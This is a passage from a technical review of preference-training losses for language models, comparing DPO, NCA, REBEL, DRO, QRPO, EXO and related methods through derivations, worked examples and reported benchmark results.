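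Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the additional responses and their rewards. The sizes of the rewards probably contributed little. The default βᵣ was 0.01, and GPT-4's scores ranged from 0 to 10. If those scores enter the formula unscaled, as the published code suggests, a lead of half a point makes the best response's label e⁵⁰ times the next one's. Barring ties, the labels are then almost exactly 1 for the best response and almost exactly 0 for the rest, so InfoNCA gets essentially the same information as the DPO run that pairs the best response with each of the others. That DPO run did worse than InfoNCA on both automatic benchmarks and slightly better in human evaluation.

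The paper also argues that the DPO variants did worse because they are not guaranteed to reach the best policy. But with labels this hard, InfoNCA's guarantee matters little in practice. When one response scores one point higher than another, InfoNCA's optimum is a log-ratio gap of 10,000, and training stops long before reaching it.

Dividing by the reference model's probability was essential. When the policy's own log-probability replaced the log-ratio, InfoNCA fell to 4.65 on MT-Bench and NCA to 5.82, both below the untrained model. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term raised the scores to 7.15 and 6.88.

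In a search over both temperatures, some DPO runs collapsed, while NCA remained stable across the range. Chen and colleagues suggest that NCA holds the policy closer to the preferred responses in the data. This helps only as far as those responses are right, as one of their sample outputs shows. The prompt asks how many times the word "a" occurs in a sentence about a bus in a parking lot, and the correct count is two. The preferred response in the dataset answers three and has a score of 9 out of 10. The NCA policy also answers three and scores 8, while the DPO policy answers 11 and scores 4.

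### Results on mathematics and code

NCA's clearest advantage was on UltraInteract, a dataset of about 220,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to problems in mathematics, coding and logic. *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* (Yuan, Cui and colleagues, 2024) introduced the dataset and used it with UltraFeedback to train the Eurus models. Chen and colleagues trained two other models the same way. The table gives scores averaged over eight tests for the two Mistral models and over twelve for Eurus.

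| Model | Before preference training | DPO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |
| Eurus-7B | 46.5 | 44.5 | 48.1 |
| Eurus-70B | 57.1 | Training failed | 59.0 |

DPO lowered the average scores of two models and failed on a third, where the implicit rewards fell without limit. On Mixtral-8×7B, accuracy on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, fell from 85.9% to 67.3% with DPO and rose to 86.8% with NCA. On the HumanEval coding test, accuracy fell from 61.0% to 47.6% with DPO and rose to 62.8% with NCA.

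The large gain on Mistral-7B may partly reflect its lack of earlier training on correct UltraInteract solutions, which the other three models had trained on before preference training. NCA raises the probability of preferred responses, so it could teach Mistral-7B those solutions as supervised fine-tuning would. About 7 of the 10 points that separate NCA from DPO come from SVAMP and ASDiv, another set of arithmetic word problems. The paper has no run of this model with supervised fine-tuning alone, which would show how much of the gain depends on the comparison with incorrect solutions. On the other three models, NCA added between 1.6 and 1.9 points.

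Some of that smaller gain also came from the data. The preference data for Eurus included multi-turn conversations, which the earlier fine-tuning had left out, and Yuan and colleagues credit them with part of the improvement on the two multi-turn tests. On the ten single-turn tests, Eurus-7B averaged 51.4 before preference training, 51.7 after NCA and 48.1 after DPO. NCA's main benefit for the 7B model was therefore avoiding the drop in score that DPO caused. Eurus-70B gained 1.7 points on the same tests.

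The training curves support the explanation based on levels. Under DPO the implicit rewards of the preferred solutions fell below zero, while under NCA they rose and stayed positive. Both papers argue that this matters more for reasoning than for conversation because a reasoning problem has few correct answers and many wrong ones, so probability that leaves a correct answer is likely to move to a wrong one. KTO, which also scores responses one at a time, raised the preferred solutions' implicit rewards even more than NCA did. KTO's average score was 48.8 with Eurus-7B and 58.4 with Eurus-70B.

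Results from three methods on one model are weak evidence that implicit reward correlates with accuracy. The two papers also share authors, data and a training recipe, so neither is an independent check on the other.

### Later losses of the same kind

*ADPO* (anchored DPO) uses the same forward softmax match as InfoNCA but allows any source for the soft labels and any model as the reference, or "anchor". Its experiments add noise to the rewards of four candidates and measure the average probability that the trained network gives to the best one (chance is 0.25). Under the heaviest noise, the pairwise method with soft labels scored 0.725, compared with 0.375 for what the paper calls standard DPO, which is the 93% improvement the paper headlines.

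That baseline leaves out the reference model, which DPO's loss includes. The anchored method with pairs and hard labels is DPO as Rafailov and colleagues defined it, and it scored 0.675 in the same setting. The best loss over all four candidates beat that version in 11 of 12 settings, by 0.02 to 0.06. The reference network had also trained briefly on clean data, which helps any method that uses it. The networks had at most 260,000 parameters and none was a language model, so the results are weak evidence about preference training at scale.

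Replacing the reference with the current policy every five epochs raised the score by 6% to 11% under three of four kinds of noise and lowered it by 1% when the test data differed systematically from the training data. But updating the reference also changes the target distribution, so the policy can go well past the original tilted distribution, as it does in online RWR.

*TokenRatio* (2026) matches probability ratios token by token instead of over whole responses. It scores each token by the expected reward if the reference model wrote the rest of the response.

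## Regressing log-ratios onto rewards

DPO, EXO and the noise-contrastive losses all turn rewards into probabilities before comparing them with the policy. It is also possible to fit the log-ratios to the rewards directly, by least squares. For the tilted distribution p,

β log( p(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) = r(x, y) − β log Z(x),

so β times the log-ratio equals the reward minus a constant that is the same for every response to a prompt. A policy that satisfies this equation for every response is the target. The difficulty is the constant, β log Z(x), which nobody can compute for ordinary rewards. REBEL cancels it by comparing two responses. Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO) learns it with a second network. Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) replaces the rewards with others for which the constant is known.

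When the policy can't reach the target, the result of a squared-error fit depends on which responses the developer trains on. If they come from the current policy, least squares follows the gradient of the reverse KL. With a fixed dataset, it generally minimizes neither the forward nor the reverse KL.

### Cancelling the constant with pairs

Write ℓ(y) for the log-ratio. As in DPO, taking the difference between two responses removes the constant, which leaves the loss

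[ r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − β( ℓ(y₁) − ℓ(y₂) ) ]².

*REBEL* (Gao, Chang et al., 2024) trains on this loss in rounds. In each round, it samples pairs of responses, scores them with a reward model and fits the differences in reward.

IPO's squared loss, by contrast, fits the log-ratio gap of every preference pair to the same target, 1/(2β). At β = 1, REBEL's target is 0.1 for two responses whose rewards differ by 0.1, and 5 if they differ by 5. IPO's target is 0.5 in both cases, because its data record only which response won.

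REBEL also replaces the reference model with the latest policy at the start of each round. If every fit were exact, one round would give the usual target, but T rounds would give the tilted distribution with β/T in place of β. Further rounds would therefore overshoot the target, as they do in online reward-weighted regression.

Gao and colleagues prove that after T rounds, at least one of the policies has an expected reward that trails any comparison policy's by at most the order of √(1/T) + √(Cε). Here ε is the mean squared error of the regression on the sampled pairs, and C is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the comparison policy to its probability under the distribution that supplies the second response in each pair. The guarantee is useful only for comparison policies that the samples cover, but it doesn't require an accurate fit on every possible response.

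Their main experiments used the TL;DR summarisation task. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to one written by a person.

| Pythia model | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 42.7 | 47.2 | 51.7 | 55.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | 53.7 | 63.1 | 67.4 | 70.2 |

The comparison with iterative DPO is the most informative because both methods trained on fresh responses scored by the same reward model, but iterative DPO used only which response in each pair scored higher. REBEL's lead of seven to eight points therefore suggests that the sizes of the reward gaps helped, although its policies also moved slightly further from the starting model. A 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with REBEL had a win rate of 78.1%, about the same as published results for PPO (77.6%) and a simpler reinforcement learning method (77.9%).

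REBEL's advantage over DPO was smaller in a second comparison. Gao and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained both methods on the best and worst. After one round, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 48.3% with REBEL and 44.9% with DPO. Without the length adjustment, the win rates were nearly equal, at 41.8% for REBEL and 41.6% for DPO. Two more rounds of REBEL raised both of its AlpacaEval win rates but lowered its score on Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, from 34.5 to 30.0, which the researchers suspect was due to overfitting.

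### Learning the constant

Pairs are expensive to collect, and users more often rate one answer with a thumbs up or down. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, therefore train on single responses with the DRO loss

½ [ r(x, y) − V(x) − βℓ(y) ]²,

where a second network learns V(x) alongside the policy. They prove that if the data cover every response the reference model can produce, the loss has a unique minimum at the tilted distribution, with V(x) = β log Z(x). Nothing in the loss forces V to take this value. It follows because the policy's probabilities must add up to one.

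With unlimited data from the same distribution, the same policy minimizes the DRO and REBEL losses. For a fixed policy, the best V in DRO is the average of r − βℓ over the training responses to the prompt, and substituting it turns the DRO loss into half the variance of r − βℓ. REBEL's pairwise loss is proportional to the same variance, because the average squared difference between two independent draws is twice their variance. Richemond and colleagues also point out that replacing the reward difference with a preference label gives the IPO loss.

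With incomplete data, DRO, like DPO, can shift probability to responses outside the dataset, because lowering βℓ by 5 for every recorded response to a prompt and raising V by 5 leaves the loss unchanged. If each prompt has only one response, V can match the rewards exactly, giving zero loss while the policy remains at the reference model. DRO therefore depends on V generalising across prompts instead of memorising a value for each one.

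In experiments that trained T5 models on UltraFeedback, DRO worked better when V and the policy had separate networks. After a shortened run with the 770-million-parameter model, DRO won 76.6% of comparisons against the starting model with separate networks, but only 55.5% with a shared one. After full training, DRO won 78.9%.

The main baseline was KTO, which also learns from single responses. With PaLM 2 as the judge, DRO won 63.4% of comparisons with KTO for the 770-million-parameter model and 57.5% for a 3-billion-parameter one. DRO received the numerical rewards, while KTO received only whether each was above the batch average, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. Richemond and colleagues did not compare DRO with DPO.

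### Making the constant computable

Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the reference model, so the distribution of their rewards r is enough to calculate it.

Estimating that average from samples is infeasible at small β, because a few very high rewards dominate it. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) works out the case of normally distributed rewards with standard deviation 1. With n samples, the standard error of the estimated constant is about (β/√n) √(exp(1/β²) − 1). At β = 0.1, a usable estimate needs about e¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 × 10⁴³ samples per prompt (the paper rounds this to 10⁴⁰).

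They avoid the problem by replacing each reward with its *quantile*, q(y), the fraction of the reference model's responses to the prompt that score no higher than y. If the rewards vary continuously, the quantiles of the reference model's own responses are uniform between 0 and 1. The partition function is then the same for every prompt:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β( exp(1/β) − 1 ).

The QRPO loss is [ q(y) − β log Z − βℓ(y) ]². Computing it requires only one response at a time and no second network. In practice, q(y) is estimated from a few responses that the reference model generates before training.

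At β = 0.1, β log Z is about 0.77, so the target raises a response's probability only if the response beats at least 77% of the reference model's responses. Unlike REBEL and DRO, QRPO fixes this threshold in advance, so the policy can't satisfy the loss by lowering the probabilities of all recorded responses together. In one experiment at β = 0.1, the preferred responses had an average quantile of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45. Training made the preferred responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely. At β = 0.01 and below, where the threshold is at least 0.95, both became less likely.

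QRPO fits its target exactly in the sense that the normalizing constant is known, but the target is not the original one. In the three-response example, A, B and C have quantiles of 2/3, 1 and 1/3, so the gaps between adjacent rewards shrink from 1 to 1/3, and the target is the one that the original rewards give at β = 3. In general, no response can gain more than a factor of about 1/β over its reference probability, or about ten at β = 0.1, however high its reward.

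The target resembles best-of-N sampling, in which the reference model generates N responses and a reward model selects the best. Using log q as the reward makes the match exact. The partition function becomes β/(β + 1), and the target multiplies the reference probability by (1 + 1/β) q^(1/β), which is the best-of-N distribution for N = 1 + 1/β. At β = 0.1, N is 11. Matrenok and colleagues found that log q worked slightly worse than q.

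The formula for Z is wrong when rewards are tied. Suppose that 20% of the reference model's programs pass every test and the rest fail. Every passing program has a quantile of 1, and at β = 0.1 the loss's target for each is ten times its reference probability, which would give the passing programs a total probability of 2. Matrenok and colleagues provide a separate calculation for rewards with only a few possible values, but they treat the share of tests passed as continuous.

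### QRPO compared with DPO and REBEL

The QRPO paper trained 225 models with each of four methods and selected the settings on separate validation data. One of the methods was SimPO, a DPO variant that drops the reference model and divides log-probabilities by response length. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model and training prompts | Before training | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
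|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 18.1 | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 18.1 | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 27.6 | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 27.2 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |

QRPO did best on Llama and roughly tied with SimPO on Mistral. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests passed, the starting model scored 20.9%. QRPO reached 32.7%, DPO 30.2%, REBEL 26.1% and SimPO 22.3%.

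The sizes of the rewards are unlikely to explain QRPO's lead. REBEL uses them but did no better than DPO here, unlike on summaries. QRPO discards them, since any increasing transformation of the rewards leaves the quantiles unchanged. QRPO adds a comparison with the reference model's own responses, so training distinguishes a pair of good responses from a pair of bad ones.

On Magpie-Air, QRPO compared each training response with only one reference response per prompt, so its estimate of the quantile was either 0 or 1. Training with a squared loss can still work, because these estimates average to the true quantile. Using more reference responses improved the results when the training responses also came from the reference model, but made little difference when the training responses came from a stronger model.

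The best chat result came at β = 0.0003, where the policy can't have come close to the target. With one reference response, the target log-ratio at that β is 8.1 if the training response wins and −3,325 if it loses. Matrenok and colleagues report that training with such small values of β improved the model quickly and then degraded it sharply. They recommend larger values, with several rounds of fresh samples, for models that must handle many tasks.

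QRPO and REBEL also showed less length bias than DPO and SimPO. For Llama trained on Magpie-Air, longer responses tended to have higher implicit rewards under DPO and SimPO, but not under the two regression methods. All four methods used scores from the same reward model, whose developers had trained it to resist length bias. DPO and SimPO reduce those scores to win-or-lose labels, which may bring the bias back. QRPO's answers could still be long. Llama trained with QRPO on UltraFeedback won 65.6% of comparisons before adjusting for length and 49.8% after.

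### Which direction of KL this is

Zero loss on every response means that the policy equals the target. When the policy can't represent the target, some error remains, and the training distribution decides where. Let

δ(y) = r(x, y) − V(x) − βℓ(y)

be the error on one response, with any constant V(x). Writing the reward in terms of the target p gives

δ(y) = −β log( π(y)/p(y) ) + c, where c = β log Z(x) − V(x).

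If the responses are held fixed, the gradient of ½δ² with respect to the policy's parameters is −βδ(y) ∇log π(y). Averaging over responses drawn from the current policy gives

β² Σ π(y) log( π(y)/p(y) ) ∇log π(y) − βc Σ π(y) ∇log π(y).

The last sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. For the same reason, differentiating KL(π || p) = Σ π(y) log( π(y)/p(y) ) gives just Σ π(y) log( π(y)/p(y) ) ∇log π(y). The gradient of the squared loss is therefore β² times the gradient of the reverse KL. For REBEL's loss, with both responses drawn independently from the policy, the factor is 4β².

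The result holds for any policy, even one that cannot represent the target. It also holds for any V(x), so this hard-to-compute constant doesn't matter when the samples are on-policy. When they are off-policy, an incorrect V biases the policy. Richemond and colleagues bound this effect, and their bound is zero if the trained policy matches the distribution of the training responses.

Richter, Boustati and colleagues proved the pairwise form of this result for approximate Bayesian inference in *VarGrad* (2020), using the variance of log(π/p) as the loss. Tang and Munos apply the same idea to the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. Half the squared log-ratio is a biased estimate of KL(π || π₀), but differentiating it with the on-policy samples held fixed gives the correct gradient, whereas differentiating the penalty in common implementations of GRPO does not.

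The samples must stay fixed during differentiation. Otherwise, the policy could reduce the loss by lowering the probability of responses that it fits badly. In the one-parameter version of the three-response example, the variance of r − ℓ under the policy's own samples is 0.31 at the reverse-KL fit, φ = 0.995. At φ = 5, where B has 99.3% of the probability, the variance is 0.06.

Least squares can also be less noisy than the usual estimate of the reverse-KL gradient. If the policy reaches the target, r − βℓ is the same for every response, so subtracting its average gives zero on every sample. *Improved sampling via learned diffusions* (2023) shows that the gradient of the variance loss then has no sampling noise, whereas an ordinary KL loss can keep the policy moving around the optimum.

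### The three-response example again

In the example, A, B and C have rewards 1, 2 and 0, and the policy gives them probabilities proportional to e^(−φ), e^φ and 1. With β = 1 and every pair equally common, REBEL minimises

(1 − 2φ)² + (2 − φ)² + (1 + φ)²,

where the terms are for B against A, B against C, and A against C. Setting the derivative, 12φ − 6, to zero gives φ = 0.5. The table shows how the answer changes with the source of the responses and the treatment of the constant.

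| Training responses | Constant | φ | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | Cancelled or learned | 0.500 | 0.186 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 1.199 |
| Reference model | Exact, β log Z | 0.61 | 0.161 | 0.543 | 0.296 | 1.248 |
| Target | Cancelled or learned | 0.577 | 0.168 | 0.533 | 0.299 | 1.234 |
| Current policy | Any | 0.995 | 0.091 | 0.664 | 0.245 | 1.418 |

Only on-policy sampling reproduces a KL fit, and it is the reverse-KL fit. Sampling from the target does not produce the forward-KL fit (φ = 0.678), because the loss squares the log-ratio errors.

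A developer can get closer to the reverse-KL fit by repeating the regression in rounds, each time drawing new responses from the latest policy but keeping the original reference model in the log-ratios. The first round gives φ = 0.50, the second 0.75 and the third 0.87, and later rounds converge to 0.995. When β is large, one round is nearly enough. At β = 10, regression on reference samples gives 0.050, and the reverse-KL fit gives 0.0526.

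With a fixed dataset, regression has the same weakness as DPO. If the dataset compares A with C w times as often as each other pair, the loss is lowest at φ = (4 − w)/(5 + w). When w exceeds 4, φ is negative and training lowers the probability of B, the best response. Knowing the exact rewards doesn't prevent this, because the policy can't express them.

### Noisy rewards

Fitting the size of a reward also means fitting its errors, but zero-mean noise averages out with enough data. If each measured reward gap is the true gap plus such noise, the expected squared loss is the noiseless loss plus the variance of the noise, which doesn't depend on the policy.

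A reward model's errors don't average out in this way, because it gives the same response the same wrong score every time. If it scores one response 0.5 too high, REBEL's target at β = 0.1 multiplies that response's odds by e⁵, or about 148. A preference label from the same reward model changes only if the error reverses the order of the two responses. Large errors also have more influence under a squared loss, whose gradient grows with the error, while DPO's gradient is bounded. QRPO limits the damage by using the score's quantile, which can't exceed 1 however inflated the score is, so the target can't raise that response above about 1/β times its reference probability.

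Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, address a different problem, in which the preferences that matter after deployment differ from those in training. Their robust versions of REBEL minimise the worst average loss over all data distributions within a set distance of the training distribution. (Such methods are also called DRO, for distributionally robust optimisation, but have no connection with Direct Reward Optimisation.)

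They measure the distance in three ways, each of which changes training differently. The Wasserstein version adds a penalty on how sharply the loss changes with the data. The KL version weights each pair in proportion to exp(loss/τ), where τ controls how strongly the weighting favours badly fitted pairs. The χ² version concentrates on pairs whose loss is above a threshold, which is recalculated at every step.

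Sahu and Wells assume that rewards and policies are linear in d known features. With n pairs per round, they prove that the squared error in the parameters shrinks in proportion to d/n, up to logarithmic factors, for the Wasserstein and KL versions. Earlier analyses of robust DPO had proved only a √(d/n) rate. For the χ² version, Sahu and Wells prove the √(d/n) rate and conjecture that d/n also holds.

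One experiment trained GPT-2 on a reward that gave 10% of its weight to anger and 90% to fear, then tested it on other mixtures of the two, using 64 prompts. Rewards for ordinary DPO and REBEL fell steadily as the mixture moved away from the one used in training. Rewards for the robust versions of REBEL fell less, and the χ² version was the most stable. A larger experiment trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on some objectives of a reward model and tested it on others. Robust REBEL again did better than robust DPO on the objectives left out of training.

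Robustness to a change in preferences can amplify the effect of noise in the rewards. The KL version gives the most weight to the pairs that the policy fits worst, which may be the pairs with the wrong rewards. Suppose the policy fits 90% of pairs perfectly and the other 10% have reward gaps that are wrong by 3, for a squared error of 9. With τ = 3, each wrong pair gets about 20 times the weight of a correct one, which raises the wrong pairs' share of the total weight from 10% to 69%. They then pull the policy away from the correct fit about seven times as hard as under ordinary REBEL. Sahu and Wells allow for zero-mean noise in their theory, but a developer whose reward model makes large, systematic errors would want to give such pairs less weight.

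## Independent comparisons of the losses

When other researchers tune the losses equally, most of the advantages claimed in 2024 shrink or disappear. DPO does about as well as the newer losses for preference pairs, and NCA does somewhat worse. There is little independent evidence on EXO and almost none on REBEL. The comparisons that come closest to isolating the effect of forward versus reverse KL only change how training weights preference pairs, and their results differ on how much the weighting matters.

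### Eight losses with the same tuning

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2025) compared four *pairwise* losses with four *pointwise* ones. A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the scores of the two responses, while a pointwise loss acts on each score separately. The pairwise losses were DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, and the pointwise losses were NCA, APO-Zero, Cal-DPO and ASFT. ORPO and ASFT score a response by its odds, π/(1 − π), instead of its log-ratio.

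The researchers fine-tuned each model on example answers and then trained it with every loss on the same preference pairs. They tried at least six values of β for each loss and, with a few exceptions, four learning rates. The whole project took about 651 GPU-days. The table shows results at each loss's best settings. The summaries column gives wins against reference summaries, as judged by GPT-4o, and the mathematics columns give average accuracy on six tests.

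| Loss | Type | Summaries, Llama 3B (%) | ArenaHard, Llama 8B (%) | Mathematics, Qwen 7B (%) | Mathematics, Qwen 14B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 35.6 | 2.6 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4 | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2 | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
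| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8 | 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6 | 17.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4 | 15.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2 | 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

On summaries, all the losses except ASFT did about equally well. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on UltraFeedback, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one. Of the 70 ways to split the eight losses into two groups of four, this one gives the largest gap, so the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. Every pairwise loss also beat every pointwise one with Mistral 7B, and on mathematics with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Using odds instead of log-ratios made no consistent difference.

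The mathematics comparison used pairs from UltraInteract, the dataset on which DPO had made some models worse in the NCA experiments. Here DPO raised average accuracy by 8 to 9 points and scored 1.6 to 2.0 points higher than NCA. The models were different, and the training data included only the mathematics problems, but the result shows that DPO can improve models on data of this kind. The comparison does not fully test NCA, because every loss used only two responses and a label for each example.

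### Why pairwise losses may do better

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of the model's capacity. A model may score both responses to one prompt high and both responses to another low. Pointwise losses train the model to remove these shared shifts, which don't affect pairwise losses. The type of loss should matter most on moderately hard tasks, because the model has capacity to spare on easy tasks and cannot learn the difficult pairs in very hard ones with either loss.

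This explanation doesn't quite fit NCA's best settings. On Llama 8B, NCA worked best at β = 0.0003. At that value, the optimal log-ratio for the preferred response is log 2/0.0003, or about 2,300, far beyond what ordinary training is likely to reach. Well short of that optimum, NCA pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down almost equally strongly, so it barely affects their shared level.

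The best settings differ more clearly in how much each loss's gradient shrinks on pairs that the policy already separates. The table shows how much of the initial gradient remains at each loss's best β for Llama 8B if training has raised the preferred response's log-ratio to 100 and lowered the rejected one's to −100.

| Loss | Best β | Share of initial push remaining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.003 | 71 |
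| IPO | 0.001 | 60 |
| NCA | 0.0003 | 97 |
| APO-Zero | 0.003 | 98 |
| Cal-DPO | 0.0003 | 94 |

DPO and IPO therefore move on to harder pairs sooner. A larger β would make NCA slow down too, but it would also strengthen the pull on the shared level. If both effects hurt, NCA would not match DPO at any value of β. The calculation would then be consistent with the capacity explanation.

The small values of β also limit what these results can show about fitting the tilted distribution. At β = 0.003, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds between two responses by e³³³. No policy in these runs can have come close to that distribution, so the comparison ranks the losses by their effect on training rather than by how well they fit the target.

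### EXO in other researchers' hands

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared DPO with 19 alternatives by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model five times with each method. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and accuracy was measured on new problems from the same set. DPO scored 49.8%, EXO 47.5% and IPO 52.4%. After correction for the number of comparisons, no alternative was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO, at 38.2%, was significantly worse.

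With five noisy runs per loss, this is weak evidence that the losses are equivalent. EXO would have had to differ from DPO by about 7 points to pass the corrected test, and a 95% interval for the difference runs from about 6 points below DPO to 2 points above. The error bars are also doubtful, because Li reports that 12 of the 20 losses ended training at identical values in all five runs, due to a bug that fixed the order of the data. Identical models should give almost identical answers under deterministic decoding, yet the reported accuracies vary for every loss. In a table, Li also describes EXO as "exponentiated gradient", which isn't how Ji and colleagues define it, so the implementation may differ from theirs.

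Li used default settings instead of tuning each loss, which probably explains SimPO's poor result. Li set SimPO's β to 0.1, while Gorbatovski and colleagues found that 20 worked best for SimPO on mathematics. SimPO applies β to the average log-probability per token, so its scale differs from DPO's. SimPO's rank also depended on model size, and at 7 billion parameters, with the same β, it came first with 85.8%, against 83.9% for DPO. Part of that change came from answer formatting, since the strict scoring rule rejects correct answers in the wrong format.

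Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues at Google (2025) ran a larger search in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, comparing 17 methods, including EXO, on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They used Reddit summaries and the Anthropic dialogue data. After consulting the methods' inventors, they tried three values for each of three settings per method, for a total of more than 3,500 runs. The leading group included DPO, IPO, GRPO, a version of REINFORCE and imitation of the best of several samples, but not EXO. Direct Reward Optimisation had reward curves similar to the leaders'. Their version of DPO collected new preferences during training, so its ranking may not apply to DPO on a fixed dataset.

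This study could detect only large differences. The judge was a 7-billion-parameter model that Spangher and colleagues estimate to be right 70% of the time. If its errors are random, a true lead of 10 points would appear as 4 points, which is close to the standard error of a win rate on their 200 test prompts. DPO, EXO and Direct Reward Optimisation all did best at the lowest learning rate tested, so testing lower rates might also change their ranking.

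### Comparisons that vary the direction

Han and colleagues came closest to a controlled test of KL direction in their f-PO experiment, which varied α for Pythia-2.8B on the Anthropic dialogue data. The best setting was near the EXO end, and its win rate was up to 20 points higher than at the DPO end.

In the rerun by Kim, Bae and colleagues, which used the same model and dataset, EXO and DPO scored within a point of each other. The studies used different parts of the dataset and different settings, so it is unclear why their results differ, but poor tuning of DPO probably contributed. Han and colleagues took β = 0.5 from the EXO experiments, while Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best DPO results with values between 0.003 and 0.1. Neither study tuned each direction separately.

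Han and colleagues also report scores for f-PO at its best α. On preference pairs, f-PO won 61.5% of comparisons with the dataset's preferred summaries and 56.0% with its preferred dialogue responses, against 55.0% and 51.0% for EXO. With a reward model, f-PO was 4 points behind EXO on summaries and 3.5 points ahead on dialogue. The f-PO runs set βₚ to 0.35 instead of EXO's 0.5, so the two methods differed in their targets as well as their divergences.

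The experiments on larger models combined f-PO with SimPO's scoring, and the results for all the other methods came from the SimPO paper. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | DPO | IPO | SimPO | f-PO | α used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 15.1 | 11.8 | 21.5 | 23.7 | 0.99 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 26.8 | 20.3 | 32.1 | 32.9 | 0.925 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 18.2 | 14.4 | 22.0 | 23.5 | 0.99 |
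| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 40.3 | 35.6 | 44.7 | 45.3 | 0.99 |

The best α is now near the DPO end, the opposite of the small-model result. At α = 0.99, f-PO is nearly the same loss as SimPO. With labels smoothed by 0.001, the weights the two losses give a pair differ by at most about 4% for margins between −5 and 3. The choice of divergence is therefore unlikely to explain f-PO's lead over SimPO in those three rows, or on Arena-Hard, where f-PO scores 28.2% and SimPO 23.4% with the Llama base model. Differences in settings or ordinary variation between runs are more plausible explanations, especially since Han and colleagues report the best result over a range of α.

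Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested a forward-KL *regulariser*, using the variant of DPO that Wang and colleagues derived from it. Its average mathematics accuracy was 26.7% with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 28.4% with the 14-billion-parameter one, 3.4 and 4.4 points below ordinary DPO. They tried fewer learning rates for this variant than for DPO. Because the regulariser changes the target, these results don't show how the direction of the fit affects accuracy.

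### How settings, length and data change the ranking

Tuning can reverse the ranking of two losses. In the scores that Han and colleagues copied for the Mistral base model, SimPO had a length-controlled win rate of 21.5% and IPO had 11.8%. Gorbatovski and colleagues also started from base Mistral 7B, fine-tuned it on UltraChat and trained it on UltraFeedback, but they searched more widely for hyperparameters. They got 23.1% for SimPO and 24.5% for IPO. The two studies used different fine-tuned checkpoints and sampling settings, but the model before preference training scored slightly lower in the later study, so a better starting point does not explain IPO's gain.

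The same β has a different effect in each loss, so sharing one value across methods does not make a comparison fair. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best values were 0.05 for DPO, 0.0001 for NCA and 20 for SimPO. Searching the same range of settings for every method can also favour some of them. On Llama 8B, DPO did best at the highest learning rate in the search and NCA at the lowest, so either might have improved outside that range.

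In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik (2026) trained several sizes of one model family over a dense grid of settings. The settings with the lowest validation loss were only weakly related to those with the best benchmark scores, so researchers cannot rely on validation loss to choose settings. Mahadik concludes that developers need to tune DPO for each model, dataset and evaluation. A new loss that its inventors tune carefully will therefore tend to beat an older one run at default settings, even if the two are equally good.

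Response length can also affect how the losses rank. For the Mistral policies, IPO led SimPO by 1.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 with the length adjustment and trailed by 1.5 points without it. SimPO, ORPO and ASFT divide log-probabilities by length during training, while DPO, IPO and NCA do not, so the two groups differ in length normalisation as well as in the shape of the loss. Length normalisation cannot explain the gap between pairwise and pointwise losses, because both types include losses with and without it.

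The choice of data may matter more than the choice of loss. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) keeps DPO fixed and compares preference datasets. A mixture selected using reward scores beat larger individual datasets across a range of benchmarks. When Lanchantin and colleagues switched DPO from recorded responses to freshly generated ones, its AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose by 30 points, far more than the gaps between well-tuned losses on fixed data.

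### Missing comparisons

None of these studies includes REBEL, so none compares it with DPO, EXO, NCA and IPO. The QRPO paper comes closest to an independent test of REBEL, which it uses as a tuned baseline competing with its own method. REBEL did no better than DPO overall.

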